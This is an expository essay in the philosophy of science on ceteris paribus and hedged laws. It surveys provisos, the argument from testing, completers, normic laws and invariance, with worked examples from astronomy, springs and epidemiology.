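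Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, gives an example from chemistry. By the law of definite proportions, a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms, so one ruby can contain five times as much chromium as another. Some long-chain molecules are exceptions because their length varies. Chemists could qualify the law with "unless the compound is like ruby, or like these chains, or something like that". DNA isn't quite like either, but it varies in length, as the chains do, and units of similar size can replace one another in it, as atoms do in ruby. Chemists can therefore give good reasons for counting DNA as an exception without first checking whether its proportions vary.

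On Earman and Roberts' reading, Hempel's provisos qualify applications of a theory and not its laws. Hempel does write that a proviso "pertains to some particular application of a given theory". He also shows how to state the one for the double star exactly, an idea he credits to the philosopher Michael Friedman:

total force on each star = gravitational force from the other star

This excludes electric forces, friction and demons without listing any of them. Earman and Roberts' reading of Hempel's example is clearly right. If a third star passes by, the predicted orbits are wrong but Newton's laws aren't. By contrast, if a rigid clamp holds a heated bar, the unhedged law of thermal expansion is itself false of that bar.

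*Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses* argues, against Earman and Roberts, that the problems of provisos and ceteris paribus clauses belong to one group of related problems, though Hempel's description of provisos also mixes them up with scepticism. The thread example gives this view some support, since replacing "weight" with "tension" turned one problem into the other.

Such a replacement isn't always possible. Economics has no term as general as "total force" for whatever might stop a price from rising. Earman and Roberts use Hempel's point to explain why. Fundamental physics implies regularities among observable things only with provisos stated in the vocabulary of physics, so a science that doesn't use that vocabulary probably can't state strict laws. For example, an earthquake can disrupt a market, but "earthquake" isn't an economic term. Lange's appeal to shared practice helps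 more in economics than in astronomy, because economists often agree about what counts as a disturbance.

### Leaving out Jupiter

Provisos are rarely true to the last decimal place. An astronomer who calculates the Earth's orbit from the sun's gravity alone ignores Jupiter, among other things. Jupiter has 1/1,047 of the sun's mass and, at its closest, is about 4.2 times as far from the Earth as the sun is. Therefore

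Jupiter's pull / sun's pull ≈ (1/1,047) × (1/4.2)² ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁵

or about 5 parts in 100,000. (It can reach about 6, because the orbits aren't perfect circles.) The proviso that only the sun pulls on the Earth is false, but Earman and colleagues give a weaker condition that may still hold. The neglected forces must be small enough that leaving them out doesn't spoil the accuracy the astronomer wants.

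Newton's theory lets her work out whether they are. When Jupiter is closest, it also accelerates the sun in the same direction, about two thirds as much as it accelerates the Earth. Only the remaining third changes the Earth's position relative to the sun. If she ignores it, her prediction will be wrong by about 400 metres after a day and a few hundred kilometres after a month. Over the following years the error swings back and forth as the planets orbit, and can exceed 5,000 kilometres.

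That is harmless for a calendar, since the Earth covers 5,000 kilometres in less than three minutes. But a navigator with that error in the Earth's position could miss Mars. Over hundreds of thousands of years, Jupiter and the other planets change the shape of the Earth's orbit enough to affect the climate.

Lange thinks a hedge can restrict a law to certain purposes. For example, Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume, is reliable at fairly low pressures and high temperatures for people who can tolerate some inaccuracy. For gravitation, it seems better to treat the purpose as part of applying the law, rather than part of the law itself. The calendar maker and the navigator use the same law, and both need it to cover Jupiter's pull so they can work out whether they can ignore that pull.

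### Uranus and Mercury

If the astronomer's prediction fails, the initial description, the proviso or the theory must be false. For Uranus, the proviso was false, because astronomers had left out Neptune. Observers in Berlin found Neptune in September 1846, within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the predictions. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, slowly moves round the sun, and the pulls of the known planets explain all but about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century. Astronomers again suspected the proviso, which is why Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, but this time the theory was wrong. In 1915, Einstein showed that in general relativity the perihelion advances in each orbit by an extra angle of

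6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where M is the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

The failed predictions alone didn't show whether a body was missing from the list or the theory was false. Astronomers needed independent evidence. They saw Neptune through a telescope but never found Vulcan. Hempel warns that scientists can't routinely blame failures on unspecified disturbing factors, because their theories would lose all predictive force.

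Scientists do sometimes blame such factors, however, and it can be reasonable. Robert Millikan found that the charges on oil drops were always whole multiples of a smallest charge, but Felix Ehrenhaft reported much smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust might have settled on the drops, that they might have evaporated, or that the battery might have weakened. Ehrenhaft took great pains to exclude these factors and still got similar results. Nobody ever fully explained his findings, but physicists gradually disregarded them because others couldn't generally reproduce them and because Millikan's ideas worked in quite different applications. Physicists had good reason to think that something had disturbed Ehrenhaft's drops, but they inferred this largely from the success of Millikan's theory elsewhere.

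### Checking that nothing else acts

"The total force equals the gravitational force" is an exact statement, but nobody can check it completely. The astronomer could find the total force on a star by measuring its acceleration, but that would cover only the time of the measurement. She needs the proviso to hold for the next ten years. Her alternative is to add up the forces she knows about, but Hempel concedes that this calculation needs its own proviso, namely that she has included every relevant influence.

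He thinks that in normal research, scientists look only for kinds of influence that some accepted theory recognizes. Nobody shields an experiment against telekinesis, because no accepted theory explains what would block it. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect against influences nobody has thought of. Anyone who relies on a proviso, whether to predict an orbit or to prove a machine safe, can put limits on the known influences but can't prove that there are no others.

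Even a familiar influence can make a prediction fail if its size is underestimated. In 1998, researchers reported that the space probes Pioneer 10 and 11 were slowing down slightly more than the known forces could explain, by less than a billionth of a metre per second each second. Some physicists wondered whether the law of gravity was wrong, as it had been for Mercury. By 2012, a detailed analysis had shown that the probes were radiating heat unevenly, which pushed them towards the sun. The original researchers had considered this push but underestimated it.

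## The objection that hedged laws say nothing

An astronomer can state exactly what she assumes about a double star, namely that the total force on each star is the gravitational pull of the other. If nobody can state a law's hedge that exactly, it is unclear whether the law has any content. Lange presented this problem as a dilemma, which he credited to Hempel. Earman and Roberts apply it to the law that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays constant. Without a hedge, the law is false, because natural disasters disrupt markets and sellers sometimes fail to notice that demand has risen. Listing these exceptions doesn't help, since there will always be more. But if economists add "unless something interferes", the law seems to mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

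That last step assumes that "something interferes" just means "something stops the price from rising". If economists can recognize an interference without first looking at the price, the hedged law rules out a case where demand rises, supply stays constant, nothing interferes and the price still doesn't rise. Lange gives the example of a historical generalization that only aristocrats became commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, distinguished himself by special gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". The list is open-ended, but a historian would know what to look for in a counterexample. Earman and colleagues accept that this generalization seems perfectly meaningful. They regard the objection about meaning as the weaker of their two, and rely mainly on an argument about testing.

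### The argument from testing

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To test a hypothesis, scientists have to derive a prediction from it, perhaps a statistical one, with the help of other assumptions.
2. "Other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" doesn't imply that a particular F is a G, or even that it probably is, unless they also assume that nothing interferes.
3. If they can check this assumption, they can put it into the law in place of the hedge, which makes the law strict.
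4. If they can't check it, the prediction depends on an untestable assumption, so the test isn't a fair one.
5. So nobody can test a law that really needs its hedge.

For example, suppose a sailor eats no vitamin C for six months and stays healthy. This counts against the law that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but only if nothing interfered, and the law doesn't specify what would count as interference.

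The second premise seems right for exclusive hedges, but a randomized experiment can test a comparative law without assuming that nothing interferes. Earman and colleagues would say that the experiment confirms an exact statistical claim about the people in the sample, which isn't a hedged law. They may be right, but people usually run such experiments because they want to treat patients outside the sample.

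The fourth premise could prove too much, because the astronomer can't fully verify that only gravity acts on her stars, yet few people would say that this makes every test of Newton's theory unfair. Earman and colleagues require only that such assumptions be testable *in principle*, and the astronomer's assumption is, because it has definite content. An ornithologist who assumes that nothing will keep a gull on the ground, however, has no general statement of what to look for.

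The third premise is the most doubtful. A vet may be able to examine a gull and establish, as well as anyone can, that nothing will stop it from flying, without being able to write down a condition that covers every bird. She can therefore test the hedged law on one bird after another without having a strict law to replace it. Earman and colleagues could reply that she hasn't checked for *every* interference, but then they need a stricter standard of checking than scientists usually apply.

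### The heated bar

Even if the argument works, it leaves alone any law whose hedge physicists can remove. Earman and colleagues think that the alleged examples from physics are all like this. For Lange's heated metal bar, the one condition they need is that no external stress acts on its boundary. They add that small stresses cause no real difficulty because physicists can calculate their effect. For a stress along the bar, the calculation is

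ΔL = L₀(kΔT + σ/E)

where σ is the stress, negative if it squeezes the bar, and E measures the metal's stiffness. A one-metre steel bar lengthens by about 0.12 millimetres when its temperature rises by 10 degrees. A squeeze of a million pascals, which is about ten times atmospheric pressure, takes off only about 0.005 millimetres.

Earman and colleagues also claim that the law is "rigorously true" when there are no external stresses, but this goes too far. Iron shrinks by about a third of one per cent as it heats through 912 °C, because its atoms rearrange into a more compact pattern. A nickel bar gets slightly shorter in a magnetic field even when nothing is pressing on it. So the law needs further conditions, but physicists can state them in physical terms and explain them. In any case, Earman and colleagues regard the expansion formula as a derived result of physics, not a law. Lange later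 conceded that the formula doesn't serve his purposes if it describes only the effect of temperature, and not the net result of all the influences on the bar.

### Why other sciences differ

Outside physics, scientists often lack the terms to state what interferes. Earman and Roberts use Stephen Schiffer's example that if a person wants something, she'll take steps to get it. She may not do so if she wants something else more, and a psychologist can state that exception in psychological terms. But the person may also fail to act because of some microscopic condition in her brain that doesn't correspond to any belief or desire. By 2002 Elliott Sober had convinced Earman and Roberts that their argument against strict laws outside fundamental physics was vulnerable, though they still thought something close to its conclusion was true.

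Earman and Roberts think a law can have exceptions and still be respectable. The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of a closed system never decreases, but the random motion of molecules can briefly decrease it. Physicists can calculate how rarely this happens on any noticeable scale. If a box contains only 100 gas molecules, the chance of finding them all in its left half at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰, and the chance is far smaller for an ordinary box, which contains vastly more molecules. Earman and Roberts call such a generalization a "near-law" because "it holds in nearly all cases" has a precise meaning. Economists have no comparable way to measure what share of all possible markets would obey the law of demand.

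Earman and Roberts conclude that a *ceteris paribus* clause is a sign of unfinished work, in which scientists have found a generalization that mostly holds in some vaguely defined circumstances and suspect that a similar but exact one exists. This seems a good description of the expansion law before anyone understood stress. It fits "birds fly" less well, since ornithologists aren't looking for an exact version.

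Earman and Roberts deny that this makes the other sciences inferior to physics, because a good science doesn't have to produce laws. One of their examples is Jeffery Paige's 1975 study of farming societies between 1948 and 1970. He found that cultivators' political activity was correlated with their economic relations to people who didn't cultivate the land, after controlling for factors such as how close progressive urban parties were. Earman and Roberts think this exact claim about a particular population can help to explain political events even though it isn't a law. They object only to inferring from it that, other things being equal, the two always go together.

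### Doing without hedged laws

The view that there are no hedged laws is a form of eliminativism. Schiffer defended it for psychology in 1991, and *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* (Fischer Servi, 2005) sets out his argument. The same mental state, such as thirst, may depend on different physical states in different brains. Suppose that "other things being equal, thirsty people drink" is true only if each of those physical states has a completer, a further condition that together with it guarantees drinking. In some unusual brain, thirst might depend on a state that has no completer. That single state would make the law false, however well it held for everyone else. Schiffer concludes that talk of beliefs and desires is useful but doesn't state truths about the world.

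Jerry Fodor, whom Schiffer was criticizing, replied with a looser definition. Even without the looser definition, Schiffer's argument seems to count more against the original definition than against the generalization that thirst makes people drink, because one strange brain would be a poor reason to deny that generalization.

James Woodward's version of the objection covers every science. He argued in 2002 that there are no *ceteris paribus* laws, but he didn't think scientists should give up the claims that other philosophers call *ceteris paribus* laws. According to Henschen's *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* (2015), Woodward holds that a causal claim can be scientifically legitimate without being a law and without a hedge. A cause needn't guarantee its effect, so exceptions don't make the claim false.

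John Snow's work on cholera illustrates this. In 1854 he compared customers of two London water companies. He counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water from the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 houses supplied from farther upstream. Most houses with polluted water had no deaths, but this doesn't refute the claim that the water caused cholera, and Snow didn't need to add "other things being equal" to protect it. Henschen argues that some causal claims still deserve the name "*ceteris paribus* law" in a sense that doesn't conflict with Woodward's view, so the dispute is partly about words.

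Earman and colleagues make a more radical proposal about the claim that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal. They think an oncologist who calls this a law states at most the trivial fact that smokers get cancer unless they don't. But she can explain what she is getting at by pointing out that smokers are more likely than other people to have lung cancer, and that compounds from tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. On one version of the proposal, her "law" is a short, imprecise way of referring to these findings. On another, she asserts that there are such findings and also expresses a commitment to explaining cancer in terms of smoking.

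In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher accepted that smoking and lung cancer were correlated, but suggested that people's genes might cause both. He and his opponents could agree about the correlation and still disagree about whether smoking causes cancer, so the causal claim can't just be short for the correlation, as the simpler version says. The version with a commitment handles this better, since Fisher could accept the findings without sharing the commitment. However, it makes a disagreement about what causes cancer look like a disagreement about research plans.

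Glymour (2002), in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, ridicules the proposal. He imagines a Russian scientist who knows only Russian data and an oncologist who doesn't know those data and has a different research programme. Both say that smoking causes cancer and naturally think they agree, but Earman and colleagues would have to tell them they don't. Glymour is right that this is absurd, but the example shows only that the scientists share a causal belief, which Woodward could accept without accepting any hedged laws.

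### The runner and the chemist

Earman and Roberts worry that scientists could protect a hedged law by quietly changing what counts as an interference whenever the data go against it, as critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing. Lange agrees that some people use hedges dishonestly. He imagines Jones, who claims that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal, and explains that he means except on a muddy track, or when he has hurt his leg, or something like that. Jones then fails on a good track in good health, and his hedge loses any definite meaning when he says that the race was on the third Sunday in March and that this is relevantly similar to mud.

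Unlike Jones, who finds his excuses only after he has lost, chemists can justify counting DNA as an exception to the law of definite proportions before they measure it. So Lange denies the third premise, that scientists who can check whether anything interferes can always make the law strict. Chemists can check whether the hedge applies to a new case by comparing that case with familiar ones, without a complete list of exceptions.

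He adds that exact wording doesn't guarantee honesty either. If chemists had made an explicit exception for polymers, which in the strict sense consist of many identical units, they could still have agreed, wrongly, that DNA had always counted as one. That's true, but an explicit condition makes it easier for an outsider to catch them.

Earman and colleagues suggest that Lange's reply is open to an objection they had made to a similar proposal. Many white substances are safe to eat, and for every one that isn't, there is a good independent explanation of the danger. But nobody thinks it's a law that white substances are safe, other things being equal. They admit that they haven't shown in detail how this applies to Lange. Still, the example seems to show that a meaningful hedge isn't enough for a law. Someone could legitimately list the poisonous white substances as exceptions, but color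 would still be irrelevant to safety, and one has to compare white substances with others to discover that.

Lange thinks a law needn't describe a regularity without exceptions. It can instead provide a rule of inference that is reliable enough for its purposes. Earman and Roberts criticized this idea in 1999, but three years later they and Smith conceded that it might be "exactly right" for hedged laws, though not for fundamental physics. Lange's example of such a rule, taken from Mill, is tide prediction. Sailors infer the height of the tide from the positions of the sun and moon, although wind and the shape of the coast also affect it. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm raised the North Sea more than two metres above the predicted tide along parts of the English coast. But tide tables are reliable on most days, and anyone can test that by comparing them with the actual tides, without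 assuming that nothing interferes.

### Verification in the limit

Glymour takes the argument from testing to mean that no finite series of observations could decisively verify or refute a hedged claim. He thinks such a claim may still be testable, because an investigator can settle on the right answer in the long run, even if she never knows that she has. Finite evidence can't conclusively verify an ordinary universal claim either.

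On his account, "normally" is like "here" and "now": what it refers to depends on who says it and when. An investigator who believes that normally X has a definite condition A in mind at each stage, and predicts that if A holds in the next case, so will X. She may change A as she learns more. If she eventually makes no more mistakes, the observations verify the claim *in the limit* when she always predicts X from then on, and refute it in the limit when she always predicts that X won't occur.

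Suppose a zoologist starts by predicting that any healthy adult bird can fly. She then finds a penguin, which can't fly, so she excludes penguins, and later ostriches and birds in small boxes. If her mistakes eventually stop, her observations verify in the limit that birds normally fly. Jones would do badly by this standard if he had to state his condition before each race, because every new excuse would follow another wrong prediction.

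Glymour therefore rejects the idea that a fair test must be able to give a conclusive result. His account also conflicts with the third premise, because the zoologist uses a condition she can check each time but doesn't treat it as the law's permanent content.

However, an investigator can cheat by choosing a condition that never holds. Someone who predicts that pigs will fly if they have wings will never make a mistake, and by Glymour's definition will verify that pigs normally fly. Glymour recognizes that people can trivialize a claim by making its conditions ever stronger, but replies that nothing forces them to and that scientists have ways of detecting it. He also says that a hedged claim is interesting partly because of how often its conditions hold, which excludes the claim about pigs. If so, verification in the limit doesn't by itself show that a hedged claim is worth having.

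Hedged claims also have the disadvantage that no single counterexample refutes them. Finding one flightless bird doesn't refute the claim that birds normally fly, the way finding one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. And a doctor choosing a treatment today gets little help from knowing that her mistakes would eventually stop. She needs to know how often the treatment has failed so far, and whether her patient resembles the people in whom it failed. Glymour is more confident that the argument of Earman and colleagues is wrong than that his own account is right.

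## Accounts of what the hedge means: completers, normality and invariance

Anyone who thinks hedged laws have content has to explain what the hedge adds. Philosophers have proposed many accounts, and nearly all have met awkward counterexamples. The accounts are easiest to compare using a law with a familiar point of failure, such as Hooke's law for a spring.

### A spring past its limit

Robert Hooke published the law in 1678. The force F needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the extension x:

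F = kx

where k is the spring's stiffness. Suppose that k is 200 newtons per metre and someone hangs weights on the spring, one kilogram at a time. (The figures are invented, but steel springs do behave this way.)

| Weight | Extension by Hooke's law | Actual extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 4.9 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 2 kg | 9.8 cm | 9.8 cm |
| 3 kg | 14.7 cm | 14.7 cm |
| 4 kg | 19.6 cm | 26.0 cm |

The fourth kilogram takes the spring past its elastic limit. Layers of atoms in the steel slip over one another and don't slip back, so when she removes the weights, the spring stays about 6.4 centimetres longer than it was. It then obeys Hooke's law again if she measures from the new length. Two kilograms will stretch it by another 9.8 centimetres.

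Physicists can explain why the law holds for small forces. The energy V of two neighbouring atoms has a minimum at their usual distance apart, so if they move a small distance x from there,

V = V₀ + ½ax² + ⅙bx³ + …

where a and b are constants for the material. There is no term in x alone because the slope is zero at a minimum. The force needed to hold the atoms apart is the slope of V, which is

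F = ax + ½bx² + …

When x is small enough, only the first term matters, and the force is proportional to the displacement. Hooke did not know this derivation, so the hedge was indefinite for him, but he could still use the law.

### Completers

Fodor used the term *realizers* for the different physical states that can underlie a mental state such as thirst. He defined a realizer's completer as a condition that guarantees the outcome together with the realizer, where neither is enough alone. For a loaded spring, the completer would include the load being below the elastic limit and the steel being sound.

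Fodor proposed a looser account of hedged laws in reply to Schiffer's argument about an unusual brain, in which the state that realizes thirst has no completer for drinking. On this account, "thirsty people drink, other things being equal" is true if every realizer of thirst has either a completer for drinking or completers for many other laws about thirst. The unusual brain is then not a counterexample, provided that thirst still makes its owner think about water and complain of a dry mouth.

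Peter Mott pointed out in 1992 that, on this account, it is also true that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. Probably no realizer of thirst has a completer for eating salt, but each has completers for plenty of other laws about thirst, and the account requires no more than that. Arnold Silverberg suggested requiring that sufficiently many of the other realizers have completers for the law in question. Earman and Roberts think this handles the salt example, but they share Silverberg's own worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "other things being equal".

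The repair may not work even for the salt case. Suppose a thirsty man is convinced that salt cures thirst, has a bowl of it in front of him, and has no reason to hold back. His thirst and these conditions together seem enough to make him eat the salt, and he wouldn't eat it without the thirst. So his thirst has a completer, and much the same conditions would complete it in most other brains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several such examples. In Schurz's, it counts as a law that, other things being equal, anyone who looks to the right will see a kangaroo, because the presence of a kangaroo there would serve as the completer. In Woodward's, it counts as a law that, other things being equal, charged particles accelerate at 10 metres per second squared. For an electron, the completer is an electric field of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ volts per metre. A different field would produce any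 other acceleration, so the same electron is subject to endless laws that contradict one another.

*Ceteris paribus* in its literal sense doesn't have this defect. *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014) explains that a law that holds with "all others being equal" must hold for every value of the other factors. A law that holds with "all others being right" requires only that the outcome follow for *some* values, and such values exist for almost any pair of events.

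Daniel Hausman tried to narrow the choice of completer by using context. When economists say that people buy more of a good as its price falls, they mean with tastes and other prices unchanged. Using context also excludes the kangaroo, since nobody who discusses eyesight has kangaroos in mind. But Earman and Roberts doubt that the context of an economic conversation could determine all the physical conditions that a strict law would need. They add that a completer that hardly ever holds is of little use to a science.

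### A promise to explain the exceptions

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) compared the hedge to a cheque. Someone who asserts a hedged law promises that every exception has an explanation, and that whatever explains it also explains something else. She doesn't have to list the possible explanations beforehand. Neptune explained why Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, and it also explained what astronomers saw through a telescope. Vulcan was proposed to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever saw it, so it didn't meet the second condition.

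This is an improvement because it excludes made-up excuses, but Earman and Roberts show that "all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal" still passes the test. A rubber ball doesn't conduct electricity, but its molecular structure explains both why it doesn't and why it conducts heat poorly. Glass marbles and wooden beads can be explained in a similar way. The opposite law, that spherical bodies do not conduct electricity, other things being equal, also passes. A copper ball is an exception, but its free electrons explain both why it conducts and why it shines.

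Schurz proved in 2001 that the problem is general. If some As are Bs and others are not, Pietroski and Rey's condition is almost empty, because it amounts to the claim that some independently identifiable factor strictly determines whether each A is a B. The spheres meet this condition as long as something always causes a sphere to conduct or not to conduct, even if its shape is irrelevant.

The account isn't completely empty, because it excludes chance, but that also makes it too strict in some cases. About three quarters of the atoms in any sample of caesium-137 decay within 60 years, so "Caesium-137 atoms decay within 60 years, other things being equal" is a reasonable rough guide for someone who stores nuclear waste. But as far as physicists know, nothing explains why one atom lasts longer than another, so nobody could keep the promise to explain the exceptions.

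The natural remedy is to require that being spherical be *relevant* to conducting electricity. Earman and Roberts suspect this would be circular, because they think people understand this sort of relevance through the idea of a law.

### A mechanism that nobody has identified

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, gets the relevance from a causal mechanism. On his account, a scientist who proposes a hedged law has a particular mechanism in mind, although she may not know how it works. "Ravens are black, other things being equal" means that ravens' natural colouring mechanism makes them black when everything it requires is present, nothing interferes with it, and nothing undoes its effect afterwards.

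Strevens imagines biologists who find a population of grey ravens. The birds seem healthy, so the biologists conclude that ravens vary in colour. Decades later, they learn that an industrial pollutant in the area blocks a step in the development of black feathers. Strevens thinks they would then decide that the grey ravens had never counted against the law that ravens are black. If so, the law already excluded the pollutant before anyone had heard of it.

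His other main example comes from astronomy. Cepheids are stars that brighten and dim regularly. In 1912, Henrietta Leavitt reported that among 25 variable stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, those with longer periods were brighter. Strevens gives the relation as

M = −2.81 log P − 1.43

where P is the period in days and M is the star's absolute magnitude, which is lower for brighter stars. A Cepheid with a period of 100 days is therefore about 13 times as luminous as one with a period of 10. Leavitt didn't know why the stars varied, but she could propose that other stars with the same mechanism would fit the same relation. Astronomers later found stars that looked like Cepheids and were much too faint for their periods. They kept the law and put the faint stars in a separate class.

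Strevens's account easily handles the spheres example, because no mechanism leads from being round to conducting electricity. It also explains what was wrong with "hysteria causes insomnia". Victorian doctors diagnosed hysteria in women whose symptoms had many unrelated causes, so the claim had no mechanism to describe. Strevens regards such a claim as defective rather than false. "Diabetes causes high blood sugar" is a milder case. In type 1 diabetes the body can't make insulin, while in type 2 it usually makes insulin but its cells respond poorly. Doctors who hadn't distinguished the two types were talking about two mechanisms at once, yet the claim was still useful.

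Strevens's account depends on facts about when two phenomena share a mechanism, and these are less clear than he hopes. He counts two phenomena as having the same mechanism if they have the same causal explanation, leaving out irrelevant details. But classical Cepheids and the fainter stars both pulsate because a layer of helium traps heat as it is compressed and releases it as it expands, and they differ mainly in mass and age. So there is one explanation of why these stars pulsate, but two of why they have the brightness they do for their period. Strevens can choose the question about brightness, since that is what Leavitt's law concerns. However, a star that departs from the formula will then usually turn out to have a different mechanism, which makes it much harder for any star to refute the law.

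The account also has a practical drawback, which Strevens accepts. Scientists who don't know what a mechanism needs may not know what their own law predicts about a given case. This is more tolerable for an astronomer who can wait decades than for someone who wants to know whether a particular raven chick will turn black.

### What normally happens

None of these accounts requires a hedged law to hold often. "There are no clouds in the sky, other things being equal" passes Pietroski and Rey's test because meteorologists can explain every cloud, but anyone who relied on it to predict the weather in Scotland would often be wrong.

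Schurz thinks that in biology, psychology and the social sciences the hedge usually means "normally". He calls laws with this hedge *normic*. He holds that "birds normally fly" implies that most birds fly, so anyone can test it by counting. He distinguishes normic laws from those with definite or indefinite hedges because reasoning from normic laws requires probability or a special logic.

Schurz also has an explanation of why such laws should mostly hold. Living things regulate themselves to stay within the limits they need to survive. People's body temperature is normally about 37 degrees, for instance, and a species whose members were usually far from their proper temperature would have died out. Regulation is imperfect, so there are exceptions, but selection keeps them in the minority. Schurz extends the argument to things that culture has selected. Turning the ignition key normally starts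 a car, presumably because people stop buying cars that usually fail to start.

On this view, a normal bird is very different from an ideal planet. No planet has only the sun's gravity acting on it; physicists describe such a planet by leaving out complications. Normal birds are common, and they can fly because of their complicated anatomy.

Selection doesn't always favour what works most of the time, though. Strevens mentions that sperm fertilize eggs, although very few ever do. Ducks lay eggs, but drakes don't, so fewer than half of all ducks may ever lay one. Linguists call sentences like "ducks lay eggs" generics, and Nickel (2010) argues in *Ceteris Paribus Laws: Generics and Natural Kinds* that they are the most natural way to express hedged laws. Schurz's argument is strong for states an animal must maintain to live, such as its temperature, but much weaker for anything that has to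 succeed only occasionally.

It also depends on the environment staying roughly the same. Rolling into a ball normally protects a hedgehog from a fox, but not from a lorry, and there is no evolutionary reason to expect it to work on a busy road.

Earman and Roberts propose a statistical definition of hedged laws, in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a hedged law must hold at least approximately under some conditions, and nobody can systematically produce violations using the techniques of the science in question. The strong form adds that those conditions hold in most of the law's intended applications. The requirement about systematic violations is severe. An ornithologist can stop any number of birds from flying by clipping their wings, so "birds fly" fails even the weak form until someone adds "unless clipped".

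Kowalenko (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, looks for the content of the hedge in the statistics that scientists already use. He discusses three studies of newborn babies whose mothers had smoked during pregnancy. The researchers measured how soon a baby's outward breath reached its fastest flow, as a fraction of the time the whole breath took. A low fraction suggests an obstructed airway. To separate smoking from everything else, they fitted an equation of the form

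Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + e

where Y is the fraction, X₁ is the mother's smoking, the other Xs are factors such as the baby's age and sex, and e is an error term. The number β₁ then gives the change in Y for each extra cigarette a day if the other Xs stay fixed. A Norwegian study put it at −0.0021, so ten cigarettes a day would lower the fraction by about 0.02. The babies of non-smokers averaged between 0.33 and 0.43 in the three studies.

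Kowalenko proposes that "other things being equal" refers to the other factors in the equation. This gives the hedge a definite content that anyone can look up. But the studies used different lists. An Australian team began with 13 factors and kept five, including family history of asthma and the mother's high blood pressure, while a Norwegian team included family income and the parents' allergies. If the proposal is taken strictly, the two teams discovered different laws, although they and everyone else thought they were studying the same effect. Kowalenko adds that a hedge implies that all further factors are negligible, given the evidence. When Ronald Fisher suggested that genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer, he was denying that a factor nobody had measured was negligible.

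In *The epistemic account of ceteris paribus conditions*, Spohn defines normal conditions in terms of belief instead of frequency. Roughly, they are conditions that aren't unexpected. He ranks possible worlds by how exceptional they are. A world of rank 0 contains nothing out of the ordinary, so a gull in it flies. A world of rank 1 contains exceptions, such as a gull that has a broken wing and doesn't fly. A world of rank 2 contains exceptions to those exceptions, such as a gull that flies despite a broken wing. A hedged law is true, relative to a ranking, if it holds in every world of rank 0.

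Hooke's law is one of Spohn's examples. It holds only if the spring is not overstretched or misshapen, its material is elastic and uniform, and its temperature is even. Physicists have worked out most of these conditions, and perhaps all. Meanwhile, people have relied on spring balances in shops and laboratories without knowing the full list, because carefully made springs normally meet the conditions in ordinary use.

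This fits the way people use the law, but expectations can be badly wrong. Before Dutch sailors saw black swans in Australia in 1697, no European expected one, so "swans are white" held in every world that Europeans regarded as normal. They were reasonable to believe it, but it would be odd to say that the law was true until the ships arrived.

### Conclusions that a reasoner can withdraw

Conclusions drawn from laws about what is normal, unlike deductive conclusions, may have to be withdrawn when we learn more. If all squares have four sides and this figure is a square, it follows that the figure has four sides, whatever else we learn about it. But someone who knows that birds normally fly and that Pat is a bird should expect Pat to fly, and should stop expecting it on learning that Pat is a penguin. She can do so without finding a mistake in her earlier reasoning or giving up the law. Logicians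 call such inferences *non-monotonic*, because adding premises can remove a conclusion.

A high probability of flight among birds in general doesn't guarantee a high probability for any particular sort of bird. Suppose a bird park has 1,000 birds, of which 950 can fly, and 40 of the other 50 are penguins. The probability that a bird chosen at random can fly is 95 per cent, but for a penguin it is zero.

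Learning something that is true of most birds can't much weaken the conclusion that a bird can fly, though learning something unusual can destroy it. Suppose that 900 of the birds wear a leg ring. Even if all 50 flightless birds have one, 850 of the 900 ringed birds can fly, which is still 94 per cent. So if birds normally fly and normally wear rings, ringed birds normally fly too. Spohn's ranked worlds give the same result, because the most normal worlds with ringed birds are the most normal worlds with birds. The probabilistic and ranked-world accounts lead to the same basic rules for reasoning with such conditionals.

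Many moral rules also work this way. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should go unless she passes a drowning child on the way, and that exception doesn't make the promise worthless. In science, a prediction from a normic law is only as reliable as the search for unusual facts about the case. A forecaster who has never asked whether Pat is a penguin has no reason to withdraw her prediction, so her confidence is little evidence that it is true.

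### Testing a law by intervention

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask what would happen if someone changed things, rather than what normally happens. An *intervention* on a quantity changes it directly and affects other things only through that change. They define an equation Y = f(X) as invariant if there are at least two values of X for which Y takes the value the equation gives when an intervention sets X to that value. Hanging a weight on the spring is an intervention on the force, and Hooke's law easily meets this definition.

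This test adds the relevance requirement that Pietroski and Rey's lacked. A copper ball hammered into a cube conducts as well as before, so its shape makes no difference. A storm usually follows a falling barometer, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause one. The definition presupposes the idea of a cause but not that of a hedged law.

Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law holds for the spring under loads up to about three kilograms, and it would hold for a thicker spring under heavier ones. The law can also be more or less sensitive to background conditions that don't appear in it. For example, heating a steel spring makes it slightly less stiff, so k changes with temperature. An engineer can state the range of loads and temperatures over which the equation holds, so there is no need to add "other things being equal".

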